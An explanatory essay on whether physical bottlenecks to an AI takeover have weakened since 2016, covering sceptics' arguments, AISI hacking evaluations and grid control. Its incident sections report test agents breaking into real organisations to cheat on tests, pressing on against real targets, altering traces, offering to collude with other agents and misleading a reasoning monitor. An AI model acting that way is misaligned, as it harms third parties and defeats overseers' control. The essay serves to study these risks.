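# Physical obstacles to an AI takeover: which have weakened since 2016

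## What sceptics said a rogue AI would lack

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not anyone dies. The usual starting point is a rogue AI, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not authorise, outside their control. Such a system would begin as software on somebody else's computers. To hold power over people, it would need physical things such as electricity, chips, machines that can lift and carry, and perhaps weapons, as well as somebody to do repairs. A bottleneck is any such need that a rogue AI could not easily meet. For years, bottlenecks were among the sceptics' best arguments, because a program cannot handle physical objects by itself and stops running when the power is cut.

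People use the terms in this area loosely. Axios' September explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists three things people mean by "doom": the extinction of the species, the collapse of civilisation, and humanity's loss of control over society. Emergency planners use "loss of control" even more broadly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A takeover would be the extreme case. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, could escape oversight for a weekend and do real damage without coming close to a takeover.

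Extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover, because a conqueror who leaves people alive can keep using their labour, while one who kills everybody loses the workers who ran the power stations and chip factories. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this connection in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. They discuss what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI: systems so fully integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that they could keep growing in number without human labour. Cotra thinks AI systems would need this self-sufficiency to exterminate humanity. They would not need it to take over, at least at first, so an argument that AI could not cause extinction leaves the question of takeover mostly open. Much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating the two as the same.

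According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Axios, today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-range planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. The sceptics based their case on the last of these, the only one that is a physical matter rather than a software capability.

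### The checklist of 2014

Lee first made the case in Vox in August 2014, partly in answer to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarised his five reasons the same month. Two concern minds. Lee thought that most of the information needed for hard problems "isn't written down anywhere", so a machine could not reach the right answers by reasoning alone. He also thought that brain simulations would go wrong the way long-range weather forecasts do, as small errors compound. The other three reasons concern the world outside the computer.

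Lee argued that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and are likely to go on doing so. Engineers might one day build robots to tend the machines and each other, but those robots would be "fantastically complex" and would need more robots to service them, and so on in an infinite regress. Life avoids this problem because it starts from the cell, a fairly simple block that copies itself, and Lee saw nothing comparable in robotics. The regress is not logically necessary, since robots could repair one another, much as doctors treat other doctors. But the system would have to be enormous, covering every trade needed to keep all its machines running, so Lee's objection still holds in practice.

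Lee's next obstacle was the need for human help. He wrote that relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power. Any plausible plan for taking over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and Lee saw no reason why a computer would recruit them better than a human scientist could. He also argued that intelligence will become cheap as it becomes abundant, while things in naturally limited supply, such as land, energy and minerals, will be valuable. A rogue AI's main asset would therefore be worth little.

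Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had moved to Rethink Robotics from iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, enough understanding of humans to outwit them, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools" to out-manipulate them. It would also need intentions of its own, which he thought recent advances in machine learning did not provide. Brooks considered each of these much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after more than a century of powered flight. He guessed that achieving all of them would take "most likely, centuries".

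In the essay, Brooks considered the Roomba perhaps the most self-directed robot then in existence. It started cleaning on schedule, found its way around rearranged furniture and circled over dirty patches of floor until they were clean, but every model still needed a person to empty its bin. In much automation, a machine likewise does nearly all of a job, but the job stops unless a person does the rest.

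In 2014 both men based their case as much on AI's limited cognitive abilities as on its lack of physical means to act. The emphasis has since shifted to the physical means. Cotra recalls in the debate that Lee would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. He doubts whether it would have enough bodies to operate.

That shift already shows in a later article for Lee's newsletter, which readers quote in the comments at Understanding AI. Lee wrote that few if any robots have the agility to fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Lee also argued that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. One reader objected that clever newcomers had conquered North America. The reply was that the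 Europeans were no cleverer than the people they met, but had brought cannons and muskets, which would have taken them decades to make from scratch.

Lee added to the list in replies to readers of a second sceptical piece, also at Understanding AI. He argued that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and that talking in person works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI "starts off with no friends" and cannot meet anyone. He also argued that thinking cannot replace physical testing. A million AIs working at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket far sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build it and see whether it flew.

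Lee's remedy, as one reader summarised it, was for humans to keep control of the physical world. His argument therefore holds only as long as people keep software away from the machinery, which the same reader pointed out could cost the economy a great deal.

### The reply to "no bodies"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known answer in 2022 in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, which covers takeover as well as extinction. He asked only whether AI systems could do this, not why they would want to.

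Earlier writers had based their arguments on superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, but Karnofsky thought the conclusion followed without it. He considered an AI that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculated that the computers used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

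The lack of a body matters less than it seems, because the AI systems could find human allies, operate robots and other equipment remotely, and pay for what they needed. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most readers would worry about that, and he saw no reason to worry less about software. He granted that people could hinder the AI systems by switching off the servers, but this did not reassure him much.

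Lee had read the essay, and in the comments at Understanding AI he said he "just couldn't get over" the step where the AI systems develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He asked how far an AI would get with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. A large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, he argued, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. A deserted island would have no port or airport, and governments would notice the deliveries. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not, but he expected anyone who tried to build a first-rate military in private to be "noticed and stopped" long before becoming a global threat.

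This is a good objection to the scenario in which an AI builds an army from nothing, because that would be slow and conspicuous, and intelligence does little to speed up construction. The objection is much weaker against an AI that uses existing, networked equipment belonging to someone else. Karnofsky expected such equipment to become more common, because businesses would find it profitable to put AI in charge of machines. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the physical world software can already operate and how much still needs a person on site.

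### RAND's four requirements

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to disprove the sceptics' view. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

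A RAND team examined three threats, including nuclear war, and published the results in May 2025. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and even if an AI launched all of them, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and fires in the most fuel-dense places would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war.

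Disease was harder to dismiss, and the team could neither rule it out as an extinction risk nor determine whether it was a likely one. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team thought someone could probably design a pathogen that killed nearly everyone it infected. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after the people who maintained its infrastructure had died. At that point, according to the report, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

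The surprising result came from the climate scenario. Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But certain industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify its starting hypothesis, but concedes that it is unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to run a very large chemical industry and hide it from international monitoring.

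Vermeer's summary is that extinction by AI would be very hard, though not completely out of the question, and that it could not happen by accident. The team found four things an AI would need:

1. an aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch weapons or the plants that make chemicals;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
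4. the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, though a takeover might need fewer. Earlier versions of all four appeared in the 2014 checklist. Brooks had said an AI would need intentions and capable tools, and Lee had listed thousands of helpers and a way to do without human repair. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposed halting AI development, because people care greatly about its likely benefits, and recommended safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

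The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, answered a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that RAND had set the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The group argued that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction later by any means and at any pace. It also doubted that an AI would have to wait for capable robots, since it could hire or convince people instead.

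The complaint about the bar is fair, and RAND's finding should not reassure anyone about takeover. But the Dutch example is weaker than the group supposes, because the German army was already in the country, with soldiers to occupy the towns and run the railways afterwards. Surrender is useful only to a victor who can be there to give orders, and software would still face the physical bottlenecks in doing that.

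### Five tests for a bottleneck

People tend to argue about bottlenecks as though each were either there or gone, when in practice they wear down by degrees. A bottleneck has eroded if it is measurably easier to pass than it was in about 2016. Five tests help to judge that:

1. Does the equipment exist?
2. Can someone run it over a network?
3. Has AI run it in a trial?
4. Has AI run it in real conditions?
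5. Does it work without people nearby?

A door lock is a harmless example. Software can't turn an ordinary metal key, but it can control a motor fitted to the bolt, so the equipment exists. If the motor is connected to the internet, so that the owner can let in a plumber from the office, the lock also passes the network test. If researchers then put the lock on a spare room and an AI agent successfully admits visitors from a list, AI has run the lock in a trial. A holiday-rental firm could provide real conditions by having the agent run its front doors for a season, with guests who arrive late or misspell their names. But someone still has to replace the batteries and free the bolt when wet weather makes the door swell, so the lock fails the last test for the same reason the Roomba did.

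The tests bear on different fears. Karnofsky's reply depends mostly on networks, since an AI needs no body to run equipment that can be controlled remotely. Analysts at RAND make a related point, warning that a single software update could turn millions of robots into bodies for hostile AI. Whether equipment works without people nearby matters most for extinction, and for any takeover that has to continue after the people it rules stop cooperating.

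Evidence that AI has run something also varies in strength. A laboratory demonstration shows that a thing is possible, but it is a poor guide to success elsewhere, because the experimenters chose the task, removed the obstacles they knew about and could start again after a failure. An incident, in which a system does something in the world that nobody planned, is better evidence about real conditions because nobody prepared them beforehand. It is still a single case, often known only from a partial account, and the failed attempts that would show how typical it is are rarely reported. Routine use is the strongest evidence, because thousands of repetitions show how often the system fails, how much repairs cost and how many staff work behind the scenes.

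A technology can take a long time to go from demonstration to routine use, as Cotra and Lee discuss. Lee saw Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. He could not say exactly why, but suspected some mixture of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin margins. He drew a similar lesson from Waymo's driverless cars. Ten years before the debate, their software handled 99% of cases correctly. Observers tried to extrapolate to 99.99%, a hundredfold cut in failures, but the date proved very hard to predict. Waymo more or less got there in the end, though Lee still expected it to need years to spread.

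Even routine use is limited evidence about rogue AI, because the owner consents to it. The rental firm in the example gave its agent the codes, answered its questions and sent a locksmith when the bolt stuck. A rogue AI would have to get the codes some other way, and either manage without a locksmith or find one willing to come without asking who was calling.

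## Breaking into computer systems

To use other people's machines, a rogue AI would need the owners' passwords, keys and permissions. It might get these by asking, paying or lying, but the most direct route for software is to break into the computers that hold them. Two of the five tests are already settled here, because computers exist and most are on a network. The open questions are whether AI has broken into systems in trials and whether it has done so in the real world.

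### The machines of 2016

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. DARPA (2016) billed it as the first all-machine hacking tournament. More than 100 teams entered. Seven reached the final after two years of preparation, and the whole contest had a budget of $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM. Each team's system ran on a supercomputer with no outside connection, so its builders could not intervene.

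DARPA sent every machine the same programs, which contained deliberate flaws. The machines had to find the flaws, prove that they could exploit them in the other teams' copies, and repair their own copies. Brumley (2018), who led the winning team, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that repairs lost points if they slowed a program or stopped it working. If a repair increased the computing resources a program used by more than about 5%, the team's machine might score better by leaving the flawed original in place. DARPA also gave each repair to the rival machines, which could copy it or look for a way round it. The contest lasted 96 rounds.

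Mayhem, from a Pittsburgh company called ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points, less than 11% ahead of the machine in last place. Together, the seven machines wrote 421 pieces of security software. Michael Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, was most impressed that one machine found a flaw modelled on a notoriously difficult one. Researchers had written papers on why no program could detect the original.

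The contest left out much of what makes real hacking hard. The programs ran on an operating system that DARPA supplied for the contest, which accepted only seven kinds of request from programs, compared with several hundred in ordinary Linux. The machines did not have to cross an office network or avoid detection by staff. The test was harder than real hacking in one respect, because nobody had analysed the software before and the machines had no list of known flaws to use.

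The next day Mayhem entered the human contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. The organisers adopted the format of the machines' contest so that it could compete. Walker had said that any finish above last would be "shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555, but the team in fourteenth place scored only 73,368. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the game, noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times. Brumley thought the machine was better than people at precise reasoning and at checking huge amounts of code. It looked only for the kinds of flaw its builders had programmed it to look for, whereas people could invent new kinds.

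Automated flaw-finding was already cheap by 2016. In a separate study of ordinary software, Mayhem tested 37,391 programs for about five minutes each and found 13,875 new bugs. It turned 250 of these into working attacks, for about $21 each. But nobody yet had a program that could take a general instruction, work its way through an unfamiliar network and recover from its own mistakes.

### How testers measure an AI's hacking skill

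The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. In its simplest test, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, that the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks two years earlier, and that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic had just announced, succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

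Each puzzle tests one skill, while a real intrusion may take dozens of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. A model that had a 95% chance of getting each step right and could not retry would finish a 32-step sequence in only about one attempt in five. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Models can retry steps on a range, which improves their odds, but they still have to notice that something went wrong.

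Another measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed real experts on just over a third of its puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, though the model itself may finish such tasks much faster.

All these results depend on the token budget. Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write, so the budget limits how much a model can try before the testers stop it. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per puzzle when it calculated time horizons, and up to 100 million on its ranges. It admits that the smaller budget understates what models can do, but without that cap the newest models solve so many puzzles that nobody can calculate a time horizon for them.

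In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

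Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because only six of its puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. AISI has only a few human timings for those six, so its time estimates are least certain for the hardest puzzles.

### What the models did on the ranges

AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

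The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. It matters more for physical bottlenecks because it involves operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as turbines, valves and switches. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary office-type computers, so the failure did not show that it was unable to attack industrial equipment. In May, a newer version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

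AISI lists several ways in which the ranges are easier than real networks. They have no active defenders and lack much of the usual defensive software. A model is not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder who does so may lose access within the first hour. The simulated attack also begins with the attacker already having some access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

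People disagree about how surprising this was. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argued that the new models followed a trend that had been visible for years. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a well-known software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and then Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. This is weak evidence against a jump in ability, because scores are capped at 100% and even a large jump could raise them only a little. AISI's figures measure hacking directly and did show a break from the trend, though the institute does not know whether it will last.

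Other sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about the publicity, but the similar results are also evidence that this bottleneck has weakened, because two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other.

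The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview and rated it excellent or good at detecting flaws but only fair or mediocre on some tasks that called for judgement, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, when given more time, often did as well or better for less money. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, improved only modestly on hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. AISI is building test ranges with active defenders, which would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

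### Attacks that people directed

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its models and traced it to a group that it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

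Those few decisions mattered a great deal. People chose the targets, built the system that the AI worked within and got round the model's safeguards. The AI also made basic mistakes. It sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The percentages are the company's own and outsiders cannot check them, but a company trying to make its product look formidable would not add a low success rate and errors like these.

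There have been other such cases. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents in their operations, and that relatively unskilled criminals had begun to profit from AI-written ransomware. The same month, the heads of the Five Eyes security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) warned that "adversaries are already using AI", quoted in SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*.

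Such campaigns suggest that a rogue AI would now need less human labour to break into computer systems. In 2016 an intrusion on this scale needed a team of skilled people, whom a rogue AI would have had to recruit. In the 2025 campaign the AI did most of that team's work, though the people in charge still set the goal and checked the results.

### Actions that nobody ordered

In each of the 2026 events, by contrast, somebody had given an AI agent a task, usually to hack something in an exercise, but nobody had told the agents to attack the organisations they attacked. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't intend.

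In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with reduced safeguards, and the models went into Hugging Face's live database to get the answers to the test. They also used a handful of accounts on other services. According to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but it saw no sign of tampering with public models.

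**Anthropic's incidents.** The news prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model got into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected in total. Anthropic had told the models that everything they could reach was a simulation, but a mistake in setting up the tests made this untrue.

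The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the company it had entered was real but continued anyway, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 released harmful code that ran on 15 outside computers, then entered the systems of a security company that had nothing to do with the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

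Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, but later withdrew that reading. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make this less plausible, the model continued, and it stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. In a simulated replay of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

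**The Medicare portal.** On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or kept any access. In one way this is the most troubling of the incidents, because the agent's task did not involve hacking. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. However, the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have.

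In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The most serious was an attempt to add harmful code to an open-source project, partly by deceiving the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

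AISI's rate of one run in twelve is far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but neither figure is an estimate of how often agents behave like this in general. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible within the rules. Its runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic's first search found 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed some others, including the run behind the fourth incident.

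Anthropic said that its models had never hidden evidence of their actions or tried to work with other agents, but its assessment did not cover the AISI incident. In that incident, an agent running an Anthropic model altered traces of what it had done and offered to cooperate with other agents.

None of these agents appears to have had an aim beyond finishing its task. But a bottleneck is a limit on ability, and an agent that breaks into a database to cheat on a test has the same ability as one that does it for a worse reason. By the end of 2026, AI had therefore passed the fourth test as well as the third, at least for systems with weak defences. Anthropic stressed that its models had used only basic methods.

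Well-defended organisations can detect and stop intrusions, as Hugging Face's security staff did with the help of their own AI agents. But the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, and the Australian government learned of its breach from OpenAI, 83 days after it happened. A takeover would depend far more on keeping control of systems than on breaking into them, and no public case shows an agent keeping control of a system once the owners knew about it and wanted it out.

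The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still studying the answers and might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers breaches that happened during testing.

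### Whether defenders can keep up

The same abilities also help people who protect computers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access to only about 50 companies so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing work on that programme, said that within a few weeks its partners had found "many thousands" of flaws they judged serious, in some cases twice as many as they usually find in a year. By Meserole's account, researchers at Berkeley made news in 2025 by finding 15 previously unknown flaws with AI, as did Google by reporting about 20. Graham's number is an insider's estimate, and some critics dismissed the restricted release as a publicity exercise, but even a tenth of that number would be a large increase over the 2025 figures.

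AI can also help defenders once an attack has begun. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre say it can sort alerts, isolate suspicious programs and withdraw a user's access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Otherwise they give organisations the standard advice to install updates promptly, control who has access and keep good logs.

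After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to write a repair, test it and get every user to install it. In 2016 DARPA cited an estimate that flaws lasted ten months on average before anyone discovered and patched them. One notorious flaw lasted nearly two and a half years and left about half a million secure servers exposed. AI can speed up the search for flaws and draft repairs, but it helps less with installing them at places like a hospital that cannot take its systems offline on a weekday.

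The Medicare case shows how slowly people can act even when the finder does most of the work. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. The email, which described the weakness and offered a briefing, arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. OpenAI certainly did take too long, but the five days before the agency confirmed the weakness would also have given a malicious intruder plenty of time.

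Small organisations are more vulnerable. Meserole singled out operators in water, energy, health care and local government, some of which have weak defences and outdated systems. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward did not justify the time. If an AI agent does the work, attackers no longer have that reason to ignore them. A break-in at an energy company can put its customers' electricity at risk.

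Cryptography may require much larger repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies will now move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are also restricting access to the research.

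Developers disagree about how widely to share the strongest models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded to the breach by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). He has a point, since a programme for 50 large companies does not directly help a rural water board. But anything that every defender can use will also reach attackers. Restricting access only delays the spread of these abilities for a limited time. Meserole warned that rivals can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs, copying much of its ability without its safeguards.

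Restricted release is an even weaker defence against a rogue AI. It keeps a model away from human criminals, but a rogue model would already be inside the company that made it or the laboratory testing it. Every action described above that nobody had ordered began in such a place, usually with safeguards off so that testers could see what the model could do. Developers and testers therefore have to provide part of the defence. AISI is now tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works, which it did not have in July. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. It also tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that nothing around it was real led the monitor to treat them as true.

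## Control of electricity grids

An intruder with access only to an electricity company's office computers can't affect the supply until their software reaches the operational technology that opens and closes switches. The effect then depends on how the people running the grid respond.

Discussions of AI takeover often treat three different abilities as one: disrupting a grid, which cuts off customers for a while; keeping it off while engineers try to restart it; and running it against the wishes of its staff, to send electricity where the attacker wants it. There is good public evidence that attackers can disrupt a grid, and much less that they could do either of the other things.

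### How people run a grid

Grids store very little of the electricity they carry, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at each moment. Operators watch this balance through the frequency, which is the number of times a second that alternating current goes back and forth (50 in Britain). The frequency falls when customers use more than power stations produce and rises when they use less.

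The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances Britain's electricity grid. According to NESO's *What is frequency?*, its staff must routinely keep the frequency within 1% of 50 hertz, and they aim for less than half that margin. They ask power stations to produce more or less as demand changes. They work from demand forecasts, and some specialists model the effect of solar radiation on the network, according to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*.

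A serious shortage of supply can permanently damage equipment and black out a whole grid for a long time. According to the US Department of Energy, the organisations that balance supply and demand on American grids may therefore order rolling blackouts, in which utilities cut off some customers to protect everyone else.

Some faults develop too quickly for control room operators to handle. Protective relays, devices installed next to the equipment they protect, detect a fault such as a tree on a power line and disconnect the line within a fraction of a second, without instructions from the control room. Repairs take much longer because a crew has to drive to the fault. If the remote controls fail, crews can also go to a substation, where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect lines, and work the switches by hand.

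No single control room runs all of America's electricity. The mainland United States has three large grids that can pass only limited amounts of power between them, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Many separate companies own the power stations, long-distance lines and local networks.

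Brown University's *Understanding the US Electric Grid* (2026) describes the grid as "still manually operated", with people in control rooms day and night. They use a lot of software but are still responsible for matching supply to demand.

### What can now be controlled remotely

The control equipment on early grids worked in isolation. It used specialised hardware and software, and much of it sat in locked rooms with no connection to the internet. A 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that utilities were replacing it with cheaper devices that use ordinary computer networks and often allow remote access. Engineers like these devices because they can see more of what the grid is doing and fix some problems remotely, but GAO concluded that the change was making the grid more vulnerable to attack. GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the local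 networks that deliver power to homes were also becoming more vulnerable, and that nobody understood well how much damage an attack on them could do.

Grid digitisation is the spread of networked sensors, meters and controls. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 71 million smart meters in 2016 and about 119 million in 2022. A smart meter mainly reports how much electricity a customer uses, so these figures are better evidence of how much information utilities collect than of how much of the grid they can operate remotely.

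Solar power has probably made more difference to control of grids. Every solar panel that feeds a grid needs an inverter, which converts its output into the alternating current the grid uses, and owners or manufacturers often manage inverters over the internet. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world's solar capacity at about 300 gigawatts at the end of 2016 and more than 1,800 gigawatts at the end of 2024. A large coal-fired power station might produce one gigawatt, from a single site that is fenced and staffed around the clock. At five kilowatts a house, a gigawatt of rooftop panels would be spread over 200,000 homes, and hardly any of the owners would know how to operate an inverter by hand.

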